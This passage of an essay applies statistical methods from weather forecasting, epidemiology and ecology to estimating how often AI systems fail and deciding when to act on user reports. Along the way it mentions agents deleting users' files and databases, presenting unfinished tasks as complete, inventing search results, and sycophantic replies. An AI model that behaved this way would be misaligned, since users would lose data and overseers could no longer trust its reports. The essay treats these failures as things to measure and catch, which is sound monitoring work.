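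Potvin, Broyles and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Modeling Framework for Correcting Reporting Bias*, point out that the identification problem may have distorted earlier corrections. A model can explain a low count with few tornadoes or with poor reporting, and unless something limits its choice, the answer will depend on quirks of the data. They divided the central United States into squares 10 kilometres wide and counted the reports in each from 1975 to 2016. For each square, the model has:

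expected reports = true number of tornadoes × reporting rate

Real counts vary around this more than they would if tornadoes occurred independently, because one storm system can produce many. The model allows for that with a negative binomial distribution, which can spread more widely than the usual distribution for random counts. The reporting rate depends only on population density:

reporting rate = r + (1 − r) × e^(−bx)

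Here *x* is how far the square's population density falls below a threshold, on a logarithmic scale. The constant *b* sets how quickly reporting declines as density falls, and *r* is the minimum reporting rate. In any square above the threshold, *x* is zero and the reporting rate is 100 percent. The model depends on this assumption that somebody reports every tornado where enough people live.

Potvin and colleagues set the threshold at about 100 people per square kilometre because reports, adjusted for regional differences, stopped rising with population at around that density. This is decent evidence that more observers would add few reports, though city residents could also be regularly missing some kind of tornado. They set the floor at 30 percent largely by judgement, because lower values gave reporting rates that seemed too low for the western plains, where the land is flat and storm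 chasers are common.

People reported only about 45 percent of the tornadoes in the region. They reported over 90 percent of those within 5 kilometres of a city of more than 100,000 people, but less than 70 percent of those 20 to 25 kilometres away.

The model explained 16 percent of the variation in counts between 10-kilometre squares, 73 percent at a scale of 50 kilometres and over 90 percent at 100 kilometres. The weak fit at small scales is mostly noise, since four decades is a short record for such a small square. But even an excellent fit would be poor evidence for the 45 percent figure, because wrong pairs of values can fit too. None of the floors that Potvin and colleagues tried fit clearly better than the others, yet removing the floor shifted "tornado alley" markedly to the west. Other reasonable choices changed the estimated overall reporting rate by only a few percentage points.

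### Strong tornadoes and changes over time

*Improving Estimates of U.S. Tornado Frequency* (Potvin, Broyles and colleagues, 2022) used a later version of the model, which estimated the threshold and the floor from the data instead of fixing them in advance. The overall reporting rate was again 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 42 to 48. People reported an average of 680 tornadoes a year, and the model estimated that 1,544 occurred. The interval leaves out uncertainty about the anchor, so the real uncertainty is wider. Canadian studies put the threshold at only 6 or 7 people per square kilometre, but Potvin and colleagues suspect that those models failed to separate reporting from frequency.

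Surveyors rate a tornado from 0 to 5 by the damage it does. The records contain 111 tornadoes a year rated 2 or higher, but the model estimates that 329 a year could have done that much damage. Some of the missing ones went unreported. Others were recorded as weak because they crossed open country, where there was little to damage.

Even 329 is probably too low. Mobile radar measurements of 82 tornadoes gave ratings that averaged 1.5 categories higher than the official ones, although researchers may have tended to measure the stronger storms. Even in a city, a tornado's strongest winds can miss sturdy buildings, so the anchor is weaker for strong tornadoes than for tornadoes in general. The severity of AI failures can be underestimated for a similar reason. If an agent runs a destructive command in an empty test folder, it does little visible damage, like a tornado in an open field, and the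 user may report a minor nuisance or nothing.

The identification problem also affects trends. The tornado reporting rate roughly doubled between 1975 and 2018, while the total number of tornadoes showed no significant change. Potvin and colleagues couldn't get this result from a single model with a trend, because attributing the trend to tornadoes instead of reporting gave the same predicted counts. One such run wrongly showed tornadoes nearly doubling. They had to analyse each five-year period separately, using the cities as an anchor each time. The Loss of Control Observatory has no such anchor, so its counts alone can't show how much of the rise in incidents came from changes in reporting.

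### What could anchor an estimate for AI?

The AI equivalent of a city would be a group of uses in which somebody notices and records nearly every failure. This could be use by a company whose staff must log each failure, by a paid panel, or by a bank that checks everything its AI system produces.

Suppose reviewers check all 50,000 sessions in such a group and find 100 failures, a rate of 0.2 percent. If the public's 10 million sessions had the same failure rate, they would contain 20,000 failures. If the public sent 400 true reports, the reporting rate would be 2 percent. But if the public's failure rate were twice as high, there would be 40,000 failures, and the same 400 reports would mean a reporting rate of 1 percent.

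The estimate therefore depends on whether a rate measured in one place or group of users also applies to others. Tornado researchers can assume this much more safely than AI developers can. Tornado frequency mostly changes gradually across the country, so when reports rise sharply at the edge of a town, the most likely reason is that more people live there. AI failures depend heavily on who is using the model and for what. A developer's own employees may write clearer instructions than the public but also set much harder tasks, so their failure rate could be several times higher or lower than the public's.

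AI failure reports also have no good equivalent of population density. Thousands of people may be able to see the same tornado, so a report is more likely where more people live, but a private conversation usually has one human witness, however many other people use the model. A developer could instead sort sessions by whether a person was watching, how experienced that person was, and whether automatic tests checked the result. But there may be some failures that no group of users notices reliably enough. Experts can miss an invented search result as easily as beginners if neither opens the source.

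### Comparing two lists

Outsiders can't set up such an anchor without a developer's help, but they can compare lists of incidents. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers tag some animals, release them, and later see how many of the animals they catch already have tags. If two lists contain n₁ and n₂ incidents and share m of them, the estimated total is:

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

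Suppose database A has 300 incidents, database B has 200, and 60 are in both. A has recorded 30 percent of B's incidents. If B's incidents are representative of all incidents, A has recorded about 30 percent of the total, so there are about 1,000 incidents. The two databases together contain 440, which leaves about 560 in neither.

Now suppose that there are 1,000 incidents, but newspapers cover only 400 and both databases rely entirely on newspapers. A records three quarters of the 400 and B records half. Their lists are the same size as before, 300 and 200, but they now share about 150 incidents, so the estimate is 300 × 200 ÷ 150 = 400. This is the correct number of incidents covered by newspapers, but it would be the same if newspapers had missed 6,000 incidents instead of 600.

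This worry is realistic. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both collect news reports. An estimate from their overlap would mostly measure how many AI incidents get into the news.

Official estimates of killings by US police had a milder form of the same fault. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) re-examined two government lists covering eight years. The lists had 1,681 deaths in common, while 1,939 were only on one and 1,704 only on the other. The formula gives about 7,290 deaths, close to the official estimate of 7,427. But for one of the lists, 26 states found deaths solely through public media, and deaths that made the news were probably also more likely to be on the other list.

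Two lists aren't enough to estimate how strongly they depend on each other, because they provide three counts and there are four unknown quantities. Lum and Ball used the typical dependence found in studies of killings in five other countries, each with three or more lists. The estimate rose to about 10,000 deaths, and the share on neither list rose from 28 to 47 percent. The accuracy of the correction depends on how comparable those countries are, but the uncorrected estimate was fairly clearly too low.

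Pacific Standard's *How Many People Are Really Killed by Police in the United States?* describes a better pair of lists. Researchers compared a media database, The Counted, with official death records, which depend less on press coverage, and estimated that the database had missed up to 7 percent of deaths. An AI incident database could similarly be compared with insurance claims or requests to recover deleted data, but it would probably be far less complete, since newspapers are much more likely to cover a killing than data loss.

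Lists that tend to include different cases cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. The Observatory and the AI Incident Database share few cases, partly because the Observatory covers scheming-related behaviour and the database covers harm. Using that small overlap in the formula would give a huge total that meant very little.

### Capture-recapture inside a developer's systems

The method may be more useful to developers, whose own logs can also be incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested it by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents while parts of the logging system crashed and restarted. A separate ledger held the true number of actions. Theodoro compared the surviving logs with the final state of the system, which shows many of an agent's actions even if no log recorded them. In 269 of 277 runs, the estimate's 95 percent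 interval contained the true number. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. Counting them all as misses would lower the success rate from 97 to 90 percent.

The comparison with the final state was essential. With only the two logs, which tended to lose records at the same time, the interval contained the true value in 10 of the 277 runs.

In separate tests with simulated losses, the method often failed without warning. On one set of tasks, its intervals contained the true value 95 percent of the time when exact identifiers linked the records, but only 40 percent when Theodoro matched records by what the action did. In another test, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose the kinds of action that left no trace in the final state. The intervals then contained the true value only 19 percent of the time, yet were barely wider than before. Incident databases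 have both weaknesses, since they match events by description and are most likely to miss the ones that leave little evidence.

### Estimating from usage figures

An analyst with no useful lists can make an estimate by multiplying published figures. Mengesha and colleagues tried this for US conversations in which someone sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They estimated from usage figures that there were 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By comparison, the AI Incident Database had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. The OECD's monitor had one for 2024 and three for 2025, after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

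The estimates start with the number of US chatbot users, multiplied by OpenAI's published figure for the share who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week and then by the share of unsatisfactory replies in OpenAI's tests. Those tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the estimates are probably much too high. But dividing the 2025 estimate by 100 would still leave 40,000, compared with six cases in the database.

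The trend could be more reliable than the totals, since an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out. Relevant conversations tripled while harmful ones rose 1.7-fold, so the rate of harmful replies fell by nearly half. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the usage figures, the researchers estimated a 59 percent probability that use grew while the rate of harm fell.

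### Correcting for a filter's mistakes

All of these methods need a reasonably clean count to start from. If an automatic classifier produces the count, its errors can distort it in both directions:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rogan and Gladen turned this around in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

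The Observatory's numbers show how much the estimate can depend on scoring accuracy. Claude gave 895 of 183,420 posts (0.488 percent) a score of 5 or more. Shaffer Shane and colleagues measured Claude's agreement with experts on 52 posts, but not its sensitivity or specificity, so the values in this table are illustrative assumptions, not findings about the Observatory. The table assumes a sensitivity of 80 percent throughout. A post is "genuine" if it describes a real incident that meets the Observatory's standard.

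| Assumed specificity | False posts among the 895 | Estimated genuine posts among all 183,420 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1,119 |
| 99.9% | 183 | 891 |
| 99.7% | 549 | 433 |
| 99.5% | all of them | 0 |

At 99.5 percent specificity, the classifier would flag about 917 posts even if none were genuine. It flagged only 895, so the formula gives a slightly negative estimate, which is usually reported as zero. At 100 percent specificity, the same formula gives an estimate of more than a thousand genuine posts.

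Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity held at 99.7 percent, raising sensitivity from 60 to 95 percent lowers the estimate only from 577 to 364. Specificity matters more because nearly all the posts are irrelevant, so even a tiny error rate among them produces hundreds of false incidents.

To measure a specificity near 99.7 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, the researchers would have to check about 11,500 posts that weren't genuine. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to an AI model that judged whether two review comments were similar. That model wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs in its calibration set. That accuracy may be good enough when a fair share of pairs are similar, but it would be far too low for finding one genuine post in 200.

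Changes in the error rate can also distort comparisons. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used AI judges to compare the accuracy of two models. On one subject, applying the same correction to both models led to high confidence that the better one was worse, because the judge's error rates differed between them. Comparisons between months could go wrong in the same way. The share of screened posts that the Observatory counted rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent during its study. If specificity fell from 99.8 to 99.4 percent over that time, perhaps because people were posting more convincing screenshots of ordinary errors, false positives could have produced the whole rise. There is no evidence that this happened, but agreement on 52 posts can't rule it out.

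Neither the formula nor any other correction can recover a failure rate from the output of a classifier that flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, an AI judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers hadn't connected those notes to the gate, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks.

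### How large must an audit be?

A random audit of conversations avoids the identification problem because it doesn't depend on user reports. But most failures are rare, so many audits will find none.

Finding none is still informative. The formula for reproducing a failure in repeated attempts also works for a sample of *n* random conversations. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5 percent chance of finding none is approximately:

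upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

If 3,000 conversations contain no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 percent, but can't conclude that the failure never happens. At 10 million conversations a day, a rate just under that limit would mean almost 10,000 failures daily.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise companies to use it even for some side effects known only from later reports, rather than calculate a frequency from the reports themselves. A small trial with no cases may give an upper limit far above the true rate, because a small trial can rule out only high rates.

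The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise the failures they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before drawing any conclusion from zero cases. If reviewers catch only 60 percent of failures, the limit from 3,000 conversations rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 percent. The ordering agent is an extreme case of this problem. Zhang and colleagues calculated from its 0 flags in 100 conversations that the rate was at most 3.7 percent, but that limit applies only to how often the gate raises a flag, and the agent's real failure rate could be far higher.

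Measuring the failure rate takes many more conversations than setting an upper limit on it. The margin of error depends mainly on how many failures the audit finds, and about 100 are enough to give a margin of roughly plus or minus 20 percent of the estimated rate.

| Underlying failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Conversations to find about 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
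| 1% | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 10 million |

For the larger numbers, a developer would need to combine a small human audit with a classifier that reads everything. One method that Fiedler tested does this without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

estimate = audited rate + λ × (classifier's rate on all conversations − classifier's rate on the audited ones)

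Suppose reviewers find failures in 1.2 percent of 2,000 conversations. The classifier flags 2.0 percent of the same 2,000 but 2.3 percent of the full million, which suggests that the sample has a slightly lower failure rate than the full million. If λ is 1, the estimate becomes 1.2 + (2.3 − 2.0) = 1.5 percent. The developer chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and λ will be close to zero if the classifier is poor. The method then relies almost entirely on the human audit, which is why it performed better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's simulations when the judge was weak. But the developer needs a separate audit for each model it wants to compare.

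### Calibrating user reports with audits

An audit can provide an estimate of the underlying failure rate, as the cities did for tornadoes. Suppose a developer audits 20,000 of the 1,000,000 conversations in March and finds 100 failures, or 0.5 percent. The full million would contain about 5,000 failures, so 100 true reports from users imply a reporting rate of 2 percent. Allowing for chance, the reporting rate is probably between 1.7 and 2.5 percent. Only the third row of the table at the start of this section is consistent with the audit.

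Dividing all the reports by the estimated total number of failures gives a much more precise reporting rate than checking how many of the 100 audited failures led to a report. If the reporting rate were 2 percent, the developer would expect about two of those 100 failures to have been reported, and finding exactly two would be consistent with any rate from 0.2 to 7 percent.

If reports double to 200 in April with no change in use, either the model has become less reliable or users have become more willing to report. A second audit of 5,000 conversations should show which. It would find about 50 failures if the failure rate had doubled and about 25 if it hadn't, and chance would rarely produce that difference. User reports can show the developer when another audit is worthwhile, so it doesn't have to audit heavily all year. A small regular audit would still be sensible, in case failures rise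 while reporting falls.

One reporting rate for all failures would be misleading, however. The next table divides the March figures among three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Found in 20,000 audited conversations | Estimated in 1,000,000 | User reports | Reporting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task presented as complete | 60 | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% |
| Invented search result | 39 | 1,950 | 5 | 0.3% |
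| Deleted files | 1 | 50 | 20 | 40% |

Users sent four times as many reports about deleted files as about invented search results, but the audit suggests that invented results were about 39 times as common. A developer that set its priorities by counting complaints would greatly underestimate how common invented results are, though it might still fix the deletions first because they do more harm.

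The figure for deletions is very uncertain because the audit found only one. Based on the audit alone, the million conversations could contain anywhere from 1 to about 280 deletions. If the developer has confirmed 20 separate deletions from user reports, the lower limit rises to 20, but the upper limit still comes from the audit.

The gap between the two limits grows as failures get rarer. Suppose a developer confirms 12 deleted databases among 100 million coding sessions, and an audit of 30,000 sessions finds none. The true rate then lies between about one in 8 million and one in 10,000. The developer can narrow this range by auditing only sessions where the failure could happen. If only 1 percent of sessions include a command that could delete a database, finding no failures in 30,000 of those would lower the upper limit for all sessions to about one in a million, with the same amount of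 reading.

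## How much confirmation is needed before acting?

How much confirmation a developer needs before acting depends on how probable the failure is, given the reports, and on how bad it would be to act on a false report or ignore a true one. A complaint about deleted files can justify an engineer's investigation long before it justifies withdrawing the product.

### Weighing reports with Bayes' rule

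Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report is if the failure is real than if it isn't.

Suppose a developer has just updated its coding agent, and about one in 50 of its past updates has made the agent delete users' files. The odds that this update has the fault are 1 to 49. A user then complains of deleted files, and the developer judges such a complaint eight times as likely if the fault exists as if it doesn't. The odds rise to 8 to 49, a probability of 14 percent.

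| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1 | 2% |
| One report | 8 | 14% |
| Two independent reports | 8² = 64 | 57% |
| Five independent reports | 8⁵ = 32,768 | 99.9% |
| One report and four that copy it | 8 | 14% |
| One report and four from people who had read it but describe their own sessions | 8 × 1.5⁴ ≈ 41 | 45% |

The copies add nothing because people would have repeated the first report whether or not it was true. Two independent reports are therefore better evidence than one report with a hundred copies. The last row gives partial weight to reports from people who saw the first complaint and then found something similar in their own work, but the 1.5 is a guess.

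Reports are independent only if, for a developer who already knew whether the fault existed, one report would give no further clue about whether another would arrive. Reports from people who have never met can fail this test if those people share a misunderstanding, as the Swiss app users did when they took sleet for hail.

A large developer needs a slightly different calculation, because it gets some complaints about deleted files every week regardless. If it expects *a* complaints without the fault and *b* with it, and *n* independent complaints arrive at random times, then:

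likelihood ratio = (b ÷ a)ⁿ × e^−(b − a)

If we expect two complaints normally and six when the fault exists, receiving five gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 in favor of the fault. Receiving only two gives a ratio of about 0.16, which is evidence against the fault because the fault would probably have produced more.

### Sources that only look independent

In the spring of 2007, somebody sent the US National Weather Service invented storm reports through its public web form. According to Claims Journal (2007), more than 25 came from one computer in a single weekend, though the form normally brought in 40 to 50 reports a month. After one false report of a tornado with injuries in Blue Mound, Illinois, a television station interrupted its programmes for about three hours.

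A forecaster at one of the service's offices said a warning usually needed support from two of three sources: radar, the wider weather conditions, and spotter reports. The hoaxer mostly wrote when there was already severe weather, and matched the time, place and damage to the storm. A report written to fit the radar will agree with it whether or not there is a tornado, so forecasters who counted the two as separate evidence overestimated how strong their evidence was. AI developers could make the same mistake if a faker read about a confirmed bug and described matching symptoms. The 2007 reports could be traced because they shared an internet address, which is a good reason to check where reports come from before multiplying their likelihood ratios.

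### Learning weights from a reporter's record

Developers can base likelihood ratios on a reporter's past accuracy. Suppose two volunteer testers review the same set of sessions. The first flags 80 percent of the real failures and 5 percent of the harmless sessions, so a flag from that tester has a likelihood ratio of 16. The second flags 90 percent of the failures but 60 percent of the harmless sessions, for a ratio of 1.5. A flag from the second tester is much weaker evidence of a failure, even though that tester misses fewer of them.

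This calculation requires knowing which sessions contained real failures, and often nobody does. The Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates the truth and the reporters' error rates together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) describes it as one of the most influential models for combining judgements from many people. A typical version works like this:

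1. Guess whether each case is a real failure, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each reporter's error rates as if those guesses were right.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability that each case is real, giving reliable reporters more weight.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) finds the model better than majority voting when reporters make different kinds of mistakes. But the model needs several people to judge the same case, including some who say that nothing went wrong. Most users only send complaints, and a user who stays silent hasn't judged anything, so the model suits a panel of testers much better than the general public. For ordinary users, a developer would probably have to settle for recording how many of each user's past reports it had confirmed.

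*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the model also assumes reporters make their errors independently and behave the same way throughout. People who copy one another break the first assumption, and the model may rate them as accurate because they agree. The second assumption fails when somebody sends good reports for a year to build a reputation and then sends a fake one.

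First-time reporters are a harder problem. With five categories of failure, the full model has to estimate 20 numbers for each reporter, which can't be done reliably from one report. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full model often overfits small datasets, treating chance patterns as real. Simpler versions use a single accuracy figure per person, but a newcomer's record is too short to supply even that, so the figure has to come from another source.

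One option is to assume that new reporters are usually right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) made a similar assumption about two language models when combining their labels. It used 400 human-checked labels to set the starting values of the model that combined them. It also gave correct answers a starting weight of 2 and each kind of error a weight of 0.5. With those weights and a simple choice between "failure" and "no failure", a newcomer would count as 80 percent accurate, so their first report would have a likelihood ratio of 4. A report from someone who had been right 18 times out of 20 would have a ratio of 8, with the starting weights included.

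That difference is modest, and enough newcomers can make up for it. Five independent newcomers have a combined ratio of 1,024, compared with 512 for three experienced reporters. But if a developer set the newcomers' ratio at 1 because most past reports from newcomers had been junk, no number of newcomers could raise an alarm.

There is some reason to distrust newcomers. FOX Weather's *Meteorologists battle storm of disinformation during severe weather outbreaks* describes falsified tornado reports from a member of a volunteer spotter network who had joined a few months earlier and had little history there. But if engineers investigate only the reports with the highest weights, newcomers never get a report confirmed, so they never build a record and remain distrusted. A developer can prevent this by investigating a random sample of reports from first-time reporters, which would also show how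 accurate newcomers are as a group.

### The cost-loss rule

Even a well-founded probability doesn't settle what to do. Forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain with the example of a governor who may have to evacuate a coastal city. Acting costs C whether or not the hurricane comes. Not acting risks a loss L, with probability p. The governor should act when the expected loss, p × L, is greater than C, or equivalently:

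act if p > C ÷ L

If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking whenever the probability of that loss is above 10 percent. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives this ratio as typical for users of weather warnings. Up to nine in ten of these precautions could prove unnecessary and the policy would still be sensible.

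The next table applies the rule to the complaint about deleted files, using invented figures. In this example, the fault, if real, would cost users $1 million before the developer found it by other means.

| Response | Cost | Loss avoided if the fault is real | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | $5,000 | $500,000 | 1% |
| Roll back the update | $180,000 | $900,000 | 20% |
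| Withdraw the model | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | 80% |

One report, at 14 percent, justifies an investigation but not a rollback. Two independent reports justify a rollback. One report copied four times still justifies only an investigation, even though it may look much more alarming on social media.

Each row compares a response with doing nothing, which makes withdrawal look better than it is. If the developer can roll back, withdrawal costs another $620,000 and prevents only another $100,000 of harm, so it wouldn't be justified even if the failure were certain to be real. Withdrawal makes sense when there is no safe earlier version or when the remaining harm is very large. If every loss in the table were ten times greater, withdrawing instead of rolling back would be worthwhile when the probability that the failure is real exceeds 62 percent.

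Palmer and Richardson acknowledge that the rule requires a number for L even when the loss includes human suffering. People will disagree about that number. For a chatbot that encourages self-harm, this disagreement could easily matter more than the quality of the reports.

The effect of false alarms on trust can also justify a higher threshold. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) models people as becoming less willing to obey warnings as false alarms accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, the best threshold for a very cheap precaution is about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings. A developer should take this effect seriously before telling customers to stop using a product, but it is a poor reason to delay an investigation or a rollback, since neither depends on customers heeding a warning.

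In Stephenson's example of a hazard that occurs one day in 30, the lowest average loss comes from a system that gives false alarms on 8 percent of the safe days. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a very large total loss should accept false alarms on 23 percent of those days. A company that could survive many small failures but not one disaster should therefore act on weaker evidence than the simple rule of minimizing average loss suggests.

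### Triage of an invented surge

Triage means deciding which reports to investigate first, which to set aside and which to act on at once. Suppose the developer releases its update on a Monday and receives 40 complaints about deleted files by noon on Wednesday. The odds that the update is at fault start at 1 to 49, and the costs are those in the table above.

1. **Preserve evidence.** Staff copy the logs of every session that users have identified, before the logs expire. They save the public posts and keep a working copy of the new version for testing.
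2. **Merge duplicates.** Twenty-four of the complaints are one viral post and its retellings. The other 16 come from 12 people, which leaves 13 separate reports. Five of these, including the original post, date from before the post spread. The developer would normally expect two in that time, or six if the update were faulty, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.5 and the probability rises to 8 percent. The eight later reports are useful leads, but publicity may have prompted them, so staff give them no weight yet.
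3. **Check records.** In four of the five early cases, the agent deleted the files just after summarising a long conversation, a feature that the update had changed. In the fifth, the user had approved the deletion. Only a fifth of all sessions include such a summary, though long sessions also give an agent more chances to delete things. The engineers judge the pattern ten times as likely if the update is at fault, which brings the probability to 48 percent.
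4. **Attempt reproduction.** Engineers repeat the steps 50 times with each version. The new one deletes the wrong files three times and the old one never does. A gap that small could be chance, so they use a ratio of 5, and the probability reaches 82 percent.
5. **Rate severity.** Everyone so far has recovered their files from backups. But the same command could delete a production database, so staff rate the fault by what it could do.
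6. **Decide.** The developer rolls back the update. It doesn't withdraw the agent, because the old version appears safe.
7. **Tell the reporters.** All 40 get a reply explaining what the company checked and found, including the user who had approved the deletion.
8. **Record the outcome.** Staff mark each report as confirmed, mistaken or unresolved. They then revise the reporters' weights and the share of updates known to have caused this fault.

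The merging in step 2 makes the biggest difference. If staff had treated all 40 complaints as independent, the fault would have looked almost certain before anyone checked the logs.

The probability passed the 20 percent threshold for a rollback in step 3, so the developer should have rolled back then and continued testing. The threshold depends on how much harm the fault could do, so the developer needs a provisional severity rating at the start. A legal deadline for reporting an incident could also arrive before the tests are finished.

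An outside database would have to do several of these steps differently.

| Step | Developer | Outside database |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Copies its logs and keeps the new version | Archives posts and asks reporters for full traces |
| Merge duplicates | Compares the total with the usual number of complaints | Merges in the same way, but rarely knows the usual number |
| Check records | Looks up the sessions | Asks the developer, and publishes its answer or refusal |
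| Attempt reproduction | Tests both versions whenever it likes | Tests the public product quickly, before the developer changes it |
| Decide | Investigates, rolls back or withdraws | Publishes, changes the quality level or corrects the entry |
| Tell the reporters | Replies directly | Also tells the developer, and publishes each revision |

The database can apply the cost-loss rule to publication. An entry marked "unconfirmed" does little damage if it is wrong and may prompt other witnesses to report, so it needs little evidence. Stating as fact that a company's agent destroys files needs much better evidence, because a mistake would hurt the company and the database's credibility.

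### What weather offices and AI companies do

US forecasters already match their response to their confidence. If a tornado is possible but the evidence is too weak for a tornado warning, they can add a "tornado possible" tag to a severe thunderstorm warning. Under the National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023), they must issue a tornado warning based on radar evidence, reliable reports or both. The highest level, a "tornado emergency", requires an imminent or ongoing threat of catastrophic damage, plus either visual confirmation from reliable sources or radar images that strongly suggest a damaging tornado. The shift leader must agree, and no forecaster may decide alone.

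A tornado emergency can require more evidence than an ordinary warning without contradicting the cost-loss rule, under which a larger loss lowers the threshold for acting. People should already be taking shelter because of the ordinary warning. The emergency adds urgency, and it would lose that effect if forecasters used it often.

Warnings also carry a label, "radar indicated" or "observed", and forecasters update them as evidence arrives. A developer could similarly tell customers early that it had reports of a fault but hadn't confirmed it. Anthropic did something like this in its public log of its September 2025 faults, which moved from "investigating" to "monitoring" to "resolved" and ended with a postmortem. Waiting to tell customers can anger them. Fortune quotes a user who, after Anthropic's postmortem in April 2026, still accused the company of having "pretended nothing was wrong".

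Forecasters have to work much faster than developers. *The I-SPIDA Warning Workflow* (National Weather Service, 2026) has six steps: identify the hazards, scan for storms, prioritise them, interrogate the most urgent one, decide and act. The agency's training material allows less than 15 seconds for choosing the storm and no more than three or four minutes for examining it. A decision not to warn is also supposed to be deliberate. Developers could apply this by recording each decision not to act on a complaint, with the reason.

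In their published accounts, AI companies' actions fit the cost-loss rule fairly well once an investigation is under way. During the sycophancy episode, OpenAI made a quick change to the model's instructions before starting the slower full rollback. Anthropic dropped its instruction to keep answers short as soon as one evaluation showed a small decline. Removing a line of instructions takes little effort, so weak evidence was enough to justify it.

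OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic update despite some expert testers' misgivings fits the rule less well. A short delay would probably have done little harm compared with a bad release to hundreds of millions of people, so even a modest probability that the testers were right should have been enough reason to wait. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such misgivings, even when its measurements look good.

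### Do numerical weights lend false precision?

Critics of numerical weights could fairly object that the engineers in the invented surge made up the ratios of 10 and 5. Multiplying guesses produces figures such as 82 percent, which look like measurements. A manager might then overrule an experienced engineer because a number fell just below a threshold, much as OpenAI gave its measurements more weight than its testers' doubts.

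Weather offices mostly avoid this by ranking their sources. National Weather Service forecasters are trained to put human observation first when they name the source of a warning, then radar evidence of debris, then other radar signs. They are also trained not to let performance statistics drive any single decision. But professional judgement can be inconsistent. IDA's *Tracking Tornado Forecasting and Warning Performance* (2025), a review by a US research organisation, found that offices with similar tornado activity perform very differently. The service had met its goal for reducing false alarms in nine of 12 years while consistently missing its goals for detecting tornadoes and warning people early enough. The review doesn't establish why offices differ, so it isn't evidence that numerical weights would do better.

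Roulston and Smith point out that anyone who issues a plain yes-or-no warning, without numbers, has still implicitly assumed something about the costs and losses of the people receiving it. A developer that waits for ten complaints before investigating has likewise chosen a threshold, and writing it down at least lets other people object to it.

The best way to use such rough numbers is to try a range of them. The estimate for the surge began with the assumption that one update in 50 has this fault. After the check of the records, the probability would have been 83 percent if the true share were one in 10, and 18 percent if it were one in 200. The threshold for a rollback was 20 percent, so only someone who assumed the lowest share would have had a reason to wait for the reproduction test, which would have raised the 18 percent to 53 percent. Engineers whose starting assumptions differ by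 a factor of 20 can therefore still agree on what to do by the end of the day.

A developer with enough past cases could also correct its thresholds. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) says that comparing a forecast probability directly with C ÷ L takes the forecast "at face value", without information about its reliability. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* instead finds the threshold that would have worked best for a forecasting system, however reliable its probabilities are. Weather services can do this because they make forecasts every day. A developer might rate only ten surges a year at about 50 percent, and if anywhere from two to eight of them turned out to be real, that would not show that the ratings were wrong.
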